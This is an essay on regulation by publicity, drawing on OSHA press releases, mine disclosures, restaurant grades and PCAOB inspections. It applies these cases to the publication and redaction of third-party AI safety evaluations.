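The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces workplace safety rules in just over half of US states, and the others run their own programmes. Together they inspect fewer than 1% of workplaces in a year. In May 2009 OSHA told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000 ($45,000 in three of the ten regions). David Michaels, who headed the agency from 2009 to 2017, called the policy "regulation by shaming". About one inspection in a hundred met the threshold.

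Each release named the employer, described the violations and went to local newspapers and trade publications. Two regional offices had already done this for years, and a draft of Matthew Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2017) gives an example from one of them. In April 2009 OSHA fined a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, $73,275 for violations that included missing guardrails and flexible cords used in place of fixed wiring. The *Gainesville Times* ran the story the day the release came out.

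Under OSHA's policy, an employer with $41,000 in penalties should get a press release and one with $39,000 should not, although the first is probably no more dangerous. The published version of *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) uses this cutoff to estimate the effect of the publicity. Johnson was mainly interested in general deterrence, so he tracked other workplaces nearby in the same industry, whose managers were most likely to have seen the news. OSHA never announced the cutoff, so employers had no obvious reason to bargain their penalties down to just below it, and Johnson found no unusual cluster of penalties there.

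Regional offices did not follow the rule closely. Crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only about 24 percentage points, according to Johnson's *Online Appendix*. When inspectors later visited other workplaces in the same industry within 5 kilometres, they found 0.40 fewer violations if the original penalty had been above the cutoff. If the press releases caused the whole difference, the effect of one release was

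−0.40 / 0.24 ≈ −1.7 violations per inspection.

This is a fall of 73% from the roughly 2.3 violations inspectors would otherwise have found. The effect was smaller over wider areas. The table's last column gives approximate 95% margins of error, calculated from Johnson's standard errors.

| Workplaces in the same industry within | Fewer violations per inspection | Percentage fall | Margin of error |
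|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 1.68 | 73% | 19% to over 100% |
| 10 km | 0.84 | 36% | 2% to 71% |
| 25 km | 0.81 | 37% | 12% to 62% |
| 50 km | 0.66 | 30% | 8% to 52% |

A fall cannot exceed 100%, so the 73% figure is best read as "large" rather than as a precise estimate. The 30% estimate is probably safer to rely on because it draws on far more inspections.

There are good reasons to think the press releases caused the improvement. In the 2017 draft, Johnson replaced the real cutoff with a series of meaningless ones and found no effect at any of them. He also looked at penalties from before 2009, when only two of the regions he studied used the $40,000 rule. Penalties above $40,000 were followed by fewer violations nearby in those two regions but not in the others. Workplaces in other industries didn't improve at any distance, as we would expect if the news travelled through trade publications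 and managers' professional contacts.

Another possible source of bias is that OSHA finds violations only at workplaces it inspects. If a press release scared the most dangerous factories into improving, they would have fewer accidents and OSHA would inspect them less often. The factories it did inspect would then no longer be comparable with those inspected elsewhere. Johnson therefore repeated the analysis using only inspections that OSHA had planned in advance. Penalties within 5 kilometres fell by an estimated 43%, compared with 45% for all inspections, but the 43% estimate was less precise and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

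The improvement lasted all three years he tracked. It was proportionally larger for repeated or wilful violations, and for those inspectors rated most dangerous, than for violations overall. That is encouraging after the restaurant studies, where an owner could earn a better grade by fixing whatever was cheapest.

### The effect on the employer named

The evidence that publicity deters later violations at the penalized workplace itself is weaker. Later inspections found an average of 1.4 fewer violations at workplaces with penalties just above the cutoff than at those just below it, which averaged about 2.5. But when Johnson left out inspections prompted by complaints, referrals or accidents, the difference shrank to 0.6 and was no longer statistically significant.

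Few workplaces get a second inspection within three years, so the study had only a few hundred cases. A named employer has also just had an inspection and a large fine, both of which may prompt improvements by themselves and leave less for publicity to add. The study therefore offers only modest support for publishing findings mainly to reform the company concerned. It offers much stronger support for publishing them to warn other companies.

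### Did fewer people get hurt?

Johnson measured injuries by counting the inspections that OSHA opened after a worker died or an accident put at least three workers in hospital. In the 2017 draft, groups of nearby workplaces had 0.13 (47%) fewer of these accidents over three years if the original penalty was above the cutoff. The number of planned inspections hardly changed, so OSHA had not become less active in those areas.

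The size of this effect is hard to believe. The 47% is the effect of crossing the cutoff, which usually did not lead to a press release. If we divide the effect by the change in the chance of a release, as before, each release would have prevented about 0.5 accidents in a group of workplaces that would otherwise have had fewer than 0.3. Serious accidents are so rare that a few more or fewer can change the estimate a lot. Injuries probably fell, since dangerous violations did, but we can't tell from this study by how much.

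Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators’ Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, give a more believable estimate that 554 press releases issued between 2003 and 2023 led to 144 fewer reported injuries in total, or about one for every four releases. They compared each county and industry that had a release with others in the same state where an inspection at about the same time had led to penalties below the cutoff. This is still a very good return for something as cheap as a press release.

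### How one press release came to equal 210 inspections

Newspapers and advocates often repeat Johnson's estimate that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release. He explained the calculation to a trade magazine in Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’*. In the three years after a typical release, OSHA inspects about 311 other workplaces in the same industry within 50 kilometres, and finds 30% fewer violations at them. An earlier study had found that an inspection leads to 48% fewer violations at the next inspection of the same workplace. The number of inspections that would do as much good as one release is therefore

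311 × 0.30 / 0.48 ≈ 194.

The published 210 presumably comes from unrounded inputs. Johnson's 2017 draft gave the figure as "at least 40", mostly because it counted only workplaces within 5 kilometres, of which OSHA inspected about 20 per release. The fivefold increase therefore comes mainly from counting workplaces over a larger area, not from a stronger effect on each workplace.

Given the margin of error on the 30% alone, the number of inspections could be anywhere from about 50 to 340. Using 28%, the low end of the earlier study's range for the effect of an inspection, would raise the estimate to 333. But the calculation assumes that an inspection improves only the workplace inspected. If neighbours hear about inspections and improve too, a press release equals fewer inspections. The calculation also leaves out workplaces that OSHA never visited, where a release may have done further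 good. OSHA can't replace inspections with press releases, because it needs inspections to find the violations it announces.

Edwin Foulke, who ran OSHA from 2006 to 2008, told Safety+Health that too many things affect safety for anyone to credit a press release with fewer injuries. The cutoff comparison mostly resolves this objection, since those other things should affect employers on both sides of the cutoff equally. He had a stronger point when he complained that the policy ignored an employer with 100 minor violations and a $5,000 penalty. Johnson's results don't show what would have happened if OSHA had publicised employers like that one.

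### Why employers cared

Company lawyers told Michaels that their clients worried more about appearing in a press release than about being fined, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy. One reason was the risk of losing customers. Starbucks stopped buying from a flavouring manufacturer a week after OSHA publicised the manufacturer's violations. But Johnson's main explanation is that employers feared their own workers would read the news and demand safer conditions or higher pay, or leave.

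If so, publicity should have a larger effect where workers have more power to make demands. Johnson split the counties by the share of workplaces inspected there in earlier years that had unions. A press release cut violations within 10 kilometres by about 75% where unions were strong, but had practically no effect where they were weak. He got a similar result when he compared states with and without "right-to-work" laws, which let workers covered by a union agreement decline to pay union dues. Non-union workplaces in strongly unionised areas also improved, perhaps because their managers wanted to give staff no reason to unionise.

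This is good evidence that local conditions matter, but it doesn't prove that workers' demands were the cause. Workplaces were not unionised at random, and states with right-to-work laws often have other policies that favour employers. Managers may also have learned from the releases what OSHA was looking for. Johnson tested this by comparing the kinds of violation that a publicised inspection had found with all other kinds. Nearby workplaces reduced both by the same number, which he takes as evidence against the learning explanation. But the publicised kinds were less common to begin with, so they fell by 25% and the others by only 15%, which makes some learning seem likely.

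Heese and Leonelli found that workers also respond more directly, by reporting hazards. In the six months after a press release, employees in the same county and industry sent OSHA about 15% more tips. The increase was concentrated in states with high union membership, where workers have less reason to fear retaliation, and after releases that mentioned OSHA's system for reporting hazards. Only tips on subjects related to the publicised violations increased significantly. Across all 554 releases, the extra tips led to about 172 more inspections, which found 845 violations.

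The increase in tips faded after about six months, while the improvements Johnson found lasted three years, so tips can't fully explain them. The tips still complicate the argument that publicity makes people less open with inspectors, because publicity about one employer's failings seems to have encouraged employees at neighbouring firms to speak up. However, an employee who reports a hazard is in a very different position from a company that must report its own mistake.

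Local newspapers also mattered. Small papers were more likely than large ones to cover a press release, and Johnson estimates that releases cut violations by 47% in areas where the main paper had a small circulation and by 26% where it had a large one. Heese and Leonelli found no significant increase in tips after releases that no news outlet covered. A press release may therefore achieve little in a town that has lost its newspaper. Johnson raised social media as a possible substitute, as a question for future research, in an interview with the American Economic Association, *Regulation by shaming* (2020).

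### Mine safety records that were already public

US mine operators must report safety information to the Mine Safety and Health Administration, which publishes it online. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, to repeat their citations and injuries in their quarterly and annual financial reports. They also had to file a separate notice whenever they received an "imminent danger order", which signals a particularly serious breach.

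The law therefore gave the public almost no new information, so it is a useful test of whether prominence matters. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines whose owners had to file these reports with mines whose owners did not. The first group had 151 owners, according to *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* (Woody). Their mines had about 11% fewer citations per hour of inspection and 13% fewer injuries than the other mines.

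Investors apparently missed safety information that was published only on the agency's website. Christensen and his colleagues describe SEC filings, by contrast, as "effectively the billboards of the financial community". Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* reports that mutual funds reduced their holdings more than twice as much when a company reported an imminent danger order to the SEC as when the order appeared only on the website. Share prices also typically fell 1.4 percentage points more when the company filed a notice. Funds that specialise in socially responsible investing reacted most.

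Greater safety came with a small loss of productivity, which fell by 0.9% at the mines whose owners had to file, relative to other mines. This decline makes the safety improvement more credible, because a company that only changed its paperwork would have had little reason to produce less per worker.

However, SEC registration is not random. Registered companies may differ from other mine owners, and anything else that changed for them in 2010 would distort the comparison. Companies also report their own injuries, so some of the 13% drop could reflect less complete reporting. The fall in citations eases this concern because government inspectors issue them.

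Johnson's study, like this one, compared prominent public findings with obscure public findings. OSHA put its inspection results in a database that anyone could download, whether or not it issued a press release. Neither study compared publication with secrecy. The results suggest that if a regulator adds a document to a website without publicizing it, the effect on safety may be much smaller than the headline figures for press releases and financial reports.

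### Posting every employer's injury records

OSHA has also tried publishing much more information, much less selectively. Employers have long had to keep a log of injuries, a report on each case and a yearly summary. A rule from OSHA (2016) required employers to submit this information electronically, and the agency planned to put it online. The Department of Labor, OSHA's parent department, said publication would let employers compare themselves with the safest firms in their industry and would create the largest public data set on workplace injuries.

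OSHA scaled back its reporting requirements in 2019 with *Tracking of Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (OSHA, 2019), under which employers submitted only yearly summaries and kept the detailed records on site for inspectors. It reversed course again in 2023 with *Improve Tracking of Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (OSHA, 2023), which provides for submitting detailed records and publishing some of the data in them.

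Unfortunately, nobody seems to have measured whether publishing employers' injury records reduced injuries. This is the closest workplace equivalent to publishing every AI incident report, because the records come from the employer, cover minor cases as well as severe ones, and involve no official finding of fault. ISHN's *Tracking on the job injuries is easier than ever*, which supported the 2016 rule, instead cited the fall in hospital admissions for food poisoning after Los Angeles introduced restaurant grades. Ho and colleagues later showed that this fall was probably due to the end of a salmonella outbreak.

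### OSHA's publicity policy in 2025 and 2026

OSHA's use of press releases has depended heavily on who is president. After Donald Trump took office in January 2017, the agency issued no enforcement news for weeks, and its first new releases covered other subjects, such as a safety partnership with builders in Ohio (ENR, *OSHA's First Trump-Era Press Releases Omit Sting For Employers*). Johnson told Corporate Crime Reporter that releases had dropped from a few dozen a month to four or five (*Matthew Johnson on Regulation by Shaming*).

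In September 2020 the Labor Department instructed its enforcement agencies in a memo to publicise cases after a court judgment or settlement, not when they first issued a citation. Employers had complained that press releases treated a first citation as final, and that the department did not correct them when it withdrew a citation or lost the case, according to Parker Poe's *US Labor Department Stops Issuing Press Releases* (2020). This is a fair complaint, but an employer that contests a citation doesn't have to fix the hazard until the dispute ends, which can take months or years, as a former OSHA official told Inside Climate News in *OSHA Just Reduced the Value of a Worker’s Life*. Under the memo, the agency would not tell nearby workers about the hazard during that time. A correction as prominent as the original release would have met much of the employers' objection without delaying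 publicity.

The releases stopped again when Trump returned to office in January 2025. Humber noted in *When OSHA stops talking, workers pay the price* that the agency had published none since January 16. According to Jordan Barab, the agency's former deputy head, OSHA did not announce a citation against Tesla over a worker's death in Texas, though the Labor Department confirmed it when Reuters asked.

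By July 2025 OSHA (2025) was again announcing new citations as well as settlements. In November the Department of Labor (2025) publicised a proposed fine of more than $1 million against a New Jersey vegetable processor after a worker died. Releases in 2026 included one in March about a bakery with repeat violations (Department of Labor, 2026) and one in July about a $174,000 settlement with the car repair chain Monro (Department of Labor, 2026).

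OSHA does not appear to have published a current rule for deciding which cases get a press release. It also has fewer serious cases to announce. Mondaq's *Fewer OSHA inspections causing alarm* reports that OSHA carried out 20% fewer inspections and found 42% fewer wilful violations between April and September 2025 than in the same months of 2024. Employers can no longer expect publicity after a serious violation, and general deterrence depends on that expectation.

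### How far an AI rule would resemble these policies

If a rule made every AI finding public, each finding would name the company and reach its competitors, as OSHA's press releases did. Frontier developers are few and follow each other's news closely, so a finding about one would probably reach the rest even without a local newspaper. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched its own records, which is the kind of response Johnson measured among factories.

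OSHA's publicity was far more selective, though, covering about 1% of inspections. In slides from a 2022 talk, also titled *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson gives a reason for publicising only the worst cases: they stand out, and the media are more likely to report them. If a regulator announced every minor fault with equal force, readers might stop paying attention. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so journalists could easily read every yearly audit. The concern therefore applies more to the many small findings inside an audit than to the audits themselves.

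Getting findings noticed would take deliberate effort. Illinois requires a developer to post its audit report on its own website, which is closer to the mine agency's web page than to a press release. The state could announce serious findings itself. Publicly traded developers could also be required to repeat them in their financial reports, as mine owners are.

OSHA's releases also followed inspections by public officials who applied detailed rules, so a manager who read about missing guardrails at a nearby plant knew what to check. An Illinois auditor will instead test whether a company has followed the act and its own safety framework. A rival with a different framework may not learn what to fix from that audit, but a detailed incident review could be more useful.

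AI engineers seldom belong to unions, but skilled ones can find other jobs, so they may have as much bargaining power as workers in the strongly unionised counties in Johnson's study. It is less certain that they would use it to demand safety. A factory worker who reads about an unguarded machine worries about losing a hand, but most of the people a dangerous AI system might harm don't work for the company that built it.

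## How publication changes inspectors and their bargaining with firms

Before New York put grades in restaurant windows, an owner had little reason to argue with an inspector over one violation point. Since 2010, a single point can decide whether the card shows an A or a B, so an owner whose kitchen has 14 points will now dispute a violation for fruit flies. An inspector can overlook the flies without consequence, but recording them is likely to bring an argument on the spot, perhaps a hearing at the city's tribunal, and an unfriendly reception at the next inspection.

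Publicity also gives inspectors bargaining power, because a firm may agree to a repair it would otherwise refuse if the inspector offers to keep the finding private. Whether publication makes inspection tougher or softer therefore depends a good deal on whether the firm can still avoid publication after the inspector has found the fault.

### What a firm will pay to keep a finding quiet

A hypothetical firm has a fault that would cost $300,000 to repair. An inspector finds it and proposes a $100,000 fine, which the firm can avoid by making the repair. If the finding became public, the firm would also lose $400,000 in business. An appeal would cost $50,000 and have a one in five chance of overturning the finding entirely. If the firm loses the appeal, it pays the fine and leaves the fault in place.

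The table gives the expected cost of each choice, in thousands of dollars.

| Rule | Pay the fine and do nothing | Appeal | Repair the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| The finding stays secret | 100 | 130 | 300 |
| The finding is always public | 500 | 450 | 700 |
| The finding is public unless the firm makes the repair | 500 | 450 | 300 |

If the finding stays secret, the firm pays the fine and leaves the fault unfixed. If the finding is always public, the firm appeals, because fixing the fault would no longer protect its reputation. The firm fixes the fault only under the third rule.

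In general, an appeal is worth making when

*q* × (*F* + *R*) > *c*,

where *q* is the chance of winning, *F* the fine, *R* the loss from publicity and *c* the cost of appealing. Without publicity, the firm would be spending $50,000 for an expected saving of $20,000. With it, the expected saving is $100,000. The firm's case is no better than before, but it now has a reason to fight.

A public default can still lead the firm to repair the fault if the published report notes the repair. In the example, repairing would be cheaper than appealing only if that note cut the loss of business from $400,000 to below $150,000.

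The third rule looks best in the table, but it has a serious weakness. A firm that knows about the fault before any inspector arrives can wait, since the repair costs $300,000 whether or not anyone has caught it. If findings are always public, getting caught costs $450,000, so a firm that thinks its chance of getting caught is above two-thirds can expect to save money by making the repair in advance. The improvements Johnson found near publicised workplaces were also made early, by managers whose own sites were not in the news.

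### Scores that stop just short of trouble

The table is based on the assumption that inspectors record whatever they find. Daniel Ho, who later re-examined the Los Angeles hospital data, tested that assumption in *Fudging the Nudge* (2012) using over 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten jurisdictions, focusing on San Diego and New York. San Diego's grades were inflated, and nearly all its restaurants received an A. Diners choosing between restaurants therefore learned almost nothing from the cards, and owners who already had an A could not earn a higher grade.

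In New York, by contrast, Ho found little consistency in what inspectors recorded, and a good score did not meaningfully predict a clean kitchen later on. In a later summary, Ho and colleagues attributed this unreliability to large differences between inspectors, although kitchens also change between visits. Publication may not have caused those differences, but it makes them matter more, because an owner with a B can plausibly say that another inspector would have given an A.

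Inflation is easiest to spot at a grade boundary. When Ben Wellington, a statistician who writes the blog *I Quant NY*, plotted New York's published scores in 2014, he found that far fewer restaurants scored 14 points, the best B, than 13, the worst A. Inspectors in Los Angeles likewise rounded restaurants up to 90.

Suppose that 100 restaurants get each of the scores 11, 12, 15 and 16. We would expect about 100 each at 13 and 14 too. If there are 170 at 13 and 30 at 14 instead, inspectors have probably moved about 70 restaurants across the line. The estimate is rough because each violation carries fixed points, so some totals naturally come up more often than others. A comparison with scores from before the city posted grades is more convincing.

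A cluster of scores at 13 doesn't show why inspectors gave them. Kindness, a dislike of arguments and bribery would all produce the same pattern. The economist Matthew Makofske examined the possibility of bribery in a 2020 article on Los Angeles County restaurants, *Mandatory Disclosure, Letter-Grade Systems, and Corruption*. Sending a different inspector each time would make favours harder to arrange, but it wouldn't stop inspectors from being generally reluctant to give Bs.

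The strongest evidence that publication itself makes inspectors more lenient comes from the randomised trial in King County. After grading began, the regular inspectors recorded fewer serious violations, but outside inspectors, whose findings diners would not see, found no significant improvement. If the kitchens were no cleaner, the regular inspectors must have been recording less. William Isaac predicted something similar for bank examiners.

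Disputes over grades also take up inspectors' time. Ho and colleagues report that New York allocated $3.2 million to introduce grading, which raised the food safety programme's budget by roughly 19%. Even so, Ho found that the system moved inspections away from the more hazardous restaurants and towards settling grades. A kitchen with 15 points gets a second visit within about a month so that it can try again for an A, which leaves the inspector less time for a kitchen with 50.

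A regulator can reduce these effects by making each decision matter less. King County based its ratings on several inspections, so one lenient visit could help a restaurant less, but its inspectors still became more lenient. Posting the number of points would remove the large difference in consequences between scoring 13 and 14, although owners would then have some reason to dispute every point.

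### A cutoff that employers did not know about

OSHA also used a penalty cutoff to decide when to issue press releases. Johnson found no sign that penalties clustered just below it, as they would have if employers had bargained to avoid publicity or inspectors had reduced penalties to spare them from it.

This does not show that workplace inspectors are immune to pressure, because most employers could not have known about the cutoff, and crossing it usually did not lead to a press release. In New York, by contrast, a 14th point on a graded visit means a B. The release also went out when OSHA issued the citation, before the settlement talks in which employers usually try to get a penalty reduced, so an employer could still win a smaller fine but could not prevent the publicity.

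The Labor Department's September 2020 memo reversed that order, so employers could negotiate over the violations before facing press coverage. The change probably made some announcements more accurate. It also gave employers with serious citations a new reason to bargain over how the settlement would describe those citations.

OSHA's secrecy about the cutoff would be hard to copy under a public default, because officials must state their reasons for withholding a finding. But they can copy OSHA's timing by publishing the inspector's finding, alongside the firm's reply, before talks over the penalty begin. Nobody can then offer to keep the finding private in exchange for a settlement.

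### Twelve months to fix a fault in private

US law sets roughly the third rule in the table for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit public companies. Congress created the board in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom.

Each PCAOB inspection report has two main parts. The first describes audits in which the firm did not gather enough evidence to support its opinion. The PCAOB publishes this part at once, naming the audit firm but not the client. The second part criticises the firm's quality control, meaning how it trains, supervises and checks its own auditors. If the firm addresses those criticisms to the PCAOB's satisfaction within 12 months of the report, the Act bars the PCAOB from publishing them.

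The bargain makes sense. A botched audit is finished and investors may already have relied on it, so delaying publication gains nothing. A weakness in training or supervision will harm future audits until the firm corrects it, and the threat of publicity gives the firm a reason to do so. Because the law sets the terms, inspectors can't offer better ones to firms they favor.

But the law leaves room for argument over what counts as fixing a criticism. The PCAOB judges the firm's efforts, and a firm that disagrees can ask the SEC to review the decision before the criticism is published. Publication can come well after the 12 months end. In October 2011 the PCAOB published its quality control criticisms of Deloitte, the first time it had done so for one of the four largest firms. The criticisms came from a May 2008 report on a 2007 inspection, so investors read them about four years after the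 inspectors' visit. An audit of an AI system may go out of date within weeks, long before findings delayed that much would be published.

Investors also never see the criticisms that firms do fix. In *Auditing the Auditors* (2010), Clive Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman compared PCAOB inspections with the older, less independent system, in which audit firms reviewed one another. They found little sign that companies used the new reports to choose an auditor. They also concluded that outsiders knew less about the quality of audit firms than before, partly because the old reviews had disclosed weaknesses and an overall verdict.

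The threat does seem to worry smaller firms. Albert Nagy (2014), in *PCAOB Quality Control Inspection Reports and Auditor Reputation*, found that firms lost significant market share after the PCAOB published its criticisms of their quality control. A firm that knows this has good reason to fix the problems on time. The largest firms may have less to fear, because a multinational company unhappy with one of the Big Four has only three others to choose from. A hospital or bank that wants a frontier AI model has similarly few developers to choose from.

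It is harder to establish whether firms fix more problems. In *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, DeFond and Lennox (2017) found that after inspectors identified more faults in audits of clients' internal controls, auditors became more likely to report weak controls at companies whose accounts contained errors. So firms do respond to inspectors, but the evidence for the 12-month rule is weaker because the rule has applied to every audit firm from the beginning, leaving no comparison group of firms whose quality control criticisms were published immediately or never.

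Firms may also try to get a better report by improving only the work they expect inspectors to examine. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay a $50 million penalty, partly because senior staff had used leaked PCAOB information about which audits would be inspected. They went back over those audits before the inspectors arrived. This could improve KPMG's inspection results without improving the hundreds of audits that weren't on the list.

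### Medicare's plan to publish hospital inspections

Unlike public inspectors, private inspectors face pressure from clients who can leave. Most US hospitals qualify for payment from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, by passing an inspection by a private accreditor that they choose and pay. The largest accreditor is the Joint Commission.

Accreditors' reports on hospitals are mostly secret, but state officials check the accreditors' work by inspecting a sample of the same hospitals soon afterwards. In the 2014 fiscal year, state officials inspected 103 hospitals and found 41 serious deficiencies, 39 of which the accreditors had missed, according to Charles Ornstein's *Secret Hospital Inspections May Become Public at Last* (ProPublica, 2017).

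In April 2017 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) proposed requiring hospital accreditors to post their inspection reports online, along with each hospital's plan for correcting its faults. Hospitals and accreditors objected, and CMS withdrew the proposal in August. The Social Security Act bars the agency from disclosing most accreditation surveys itself, and CMS said that making accreditors do it might look like a way around the ban.

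After the withdrawal, the main question of how publication would affect accreditation remained untested. Publication could have embarrassed accreditors into inspecting more carefully, because anyone could have compared their reports with the state's. It could also have led hospitals to choose whichever accreditor wrote the most lenient reports. That risk exists wherever the inspected firm picks its inspector, and it would apply to the auditors whom AI developers must hire in Illinois.

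Still, the 39 missed deficiencies count against the view that confidentiality makes inspectors frank. Some of the faults may have arisen between the two visits, and accreditors and state officials don't classify every fault in the same way. But the accreditors had the privacy that bankers say is essential, and on this evidence it did not make them thorough. The risk of losing a client may soften an inspector as much as publicity does.

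### What AI companies can remove from a report

No US law yet determines what an evaluator working inside an AI company may publish. The two sides settle it by contract before the work begins, when neither knows what the evaluator will find. A company that agrees in advance to a short list of redactable subjects can't tailor the list to a particular embarrassing finding. A broad right to redact removes this protection, because it postpones the real bargaining until the draft is written.

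The terms changed several times in 2026. Four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) approved which non-public facts METR could disclose in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR said that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

Anthropic offered more in October, when it gave a METR team access like an employee's. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. The evaluators would see that material and publish reasoned conclusions instead.

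A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), quotes the main terms of Anthropic's arrangement with METR. Anthropic cannot veto a METR report and can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, attorney-client privileged material and details of model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

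Anthropic had much broader rights over METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came out three weeks later. The company could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted information.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots in November with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The details vary by assessor. Apollo may publish information from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Transluce may not publish any results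 about models that OpenAI uses only in-house, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Agreement | What the company may redact | What the evaluator may tell readers | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR, announced in October | Narrow categories fixed beforehand | Whether it thinks a redaction was justified | No veto for Anthropic |
| Anthropic and METR, for the November report on AI research | Any non-public information | That Anthropic redacted material, and whether findings depended on it | METR describes every redaction that was important to its conclusions |
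| OpenAI and Apollo | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect the conclusions and readers' ability to judge them | Staff conversations need attestation or independent proof |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Whether restrictions meaningfully affected the conclusions | Nothing on in-house models; a board committee gets the full version |

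Apollo's protection for unfavourable findings matches what Charnock and colleagues recommend, but the attestation rule weakens that protection. If an engineer tells Apollo that a manager ignored a warning and no document confirms it, OpenAI can keep the claim out of the report by declining to attest to it. Apollo may then tell readers that OpenAI declined and how this limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule also protects OpenAI against hearsay, which is reasonable when one mistaken remark could end up in the newspapers.

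The ban on publishing results about in-house models is more troubling. The Hugging Face break-in began in internal testing, and Transluce will have access to at least one unreleased OpenAI model. If the worst behaviour Transluce sees comes from that model, its report will go to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee but not to the public.

### Does the right to complain protect the evidence?

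All four agreements in the table let the evaluator tell readers about redactions. This is supposed to give the evaluator leverage, because a company may prefer to leave important evidence in the report rather than have a published statement that it removed it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and describes OpenAI's agreement to it as an essential part of the pilot.

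METR's November report suggests that the counter-threat is weak when a company badly wants to keep something from its rivals. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR said so at the top of the report and added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic explained that it had removed confidential details that might help its competitors move faster, which is a serious reason, especially in a report about how much AI is speeding up AI research. But readers had to take METR's judgement on trust, and METR found some redactions hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

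The narrower terms announced in October might have saved some of that evidence, depending on how the preset categories treat information about the pace of research. A company could present that information as either a safety matter or a trade secret.

Evaluators can also reveal bargaining over wording. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares how Anthropic described the same estimate in a public risk report and in a fuller private version. In the public report, the company said that AI was speeding up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version, its central estimate was just below a factor of two, and it considered a factor above two plausible. The evaluator METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

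Nothing in the public sentence was false, and no redaction rule would have caught it. Only someone who had read both versions could show that the company had used a round number in the way that made it look better. Graded publication creates many such pairs, and this one suggests that at least one outsider should have the right to read both versions and comment publicly.

METR used a similar method in early 2026, when it reviewed two versions of Anthropic's risk report on its Claude Opus 4.6 model, dated February 11 and March 3. It published both reviews with an account of how they differed, so anyone could see what had changed between the first draft METR read and the later one. A reader who sees only the final text can't tell whether the evaluator persuaded the company to make a correction or the company persuaded the evaluator to drop a criticism. For another review, *Updated Review of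 "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR staff read five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, and tried to mark where non-public evidence had shaped their conclusions.

### Bargaining over access

An evaluator that doesn't depend on a client's fees can still lose access. Anthropic does not pay METR, which takes no donations from AI companies or their staff, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). Transluce also accepts no payment for its OpenAI pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. These rules address the hospital accreditors' problem, but not David Krueger's objection that evaluators want to be invited back. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their six-week pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details, so Transluce will be writing its report on the pilot while negotiating the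 next assessment.

So far METR has been willing to disagree publicly with the companies it reviews. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Such a finding is unwelcome to a company preparing to sell shares. IT之家 reported in October that Anthropic's planned listing could value it at more than $2 trillion and that much of its presentation to investors was about safety. If a bad finding cut that value by a tenth of one percent, shareholders would lose more than $2 billion. Companies with that much at stake will care about what is redacted.

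A company that has given up its veto can still limit what an evaluator sees. OpenAI approves each Transluce staff member who comes on site and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. The committee is independent of management, but it is not an outside tribunal like the one that hears New York's restaurant appeals.

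This kind of bargaining became public within three weeks of OpenAI's announcement. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that AI safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of the employee-like access that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had promised. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on December 4 that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed its four-month pilot and that the limits might prevent a firm conclusion.

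Apollo's complaint became public while the pilot was still running, early enough for OpenAI to change course. If evaluators could speak only in a final report, a company could narrow the work in the first month and face criticism only after it was too late to examine what had been left out. Companies could also easily avoid bad findings by refusing access if the public default covered findings but not refusals.

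## Do people report less when reports become public?

The bargaining over restaurant grades and AI audits starts after an outsider has found a problem. But outsiders often learn of a problem only because an insider reports it, and people may stop reporting if their reports become public.

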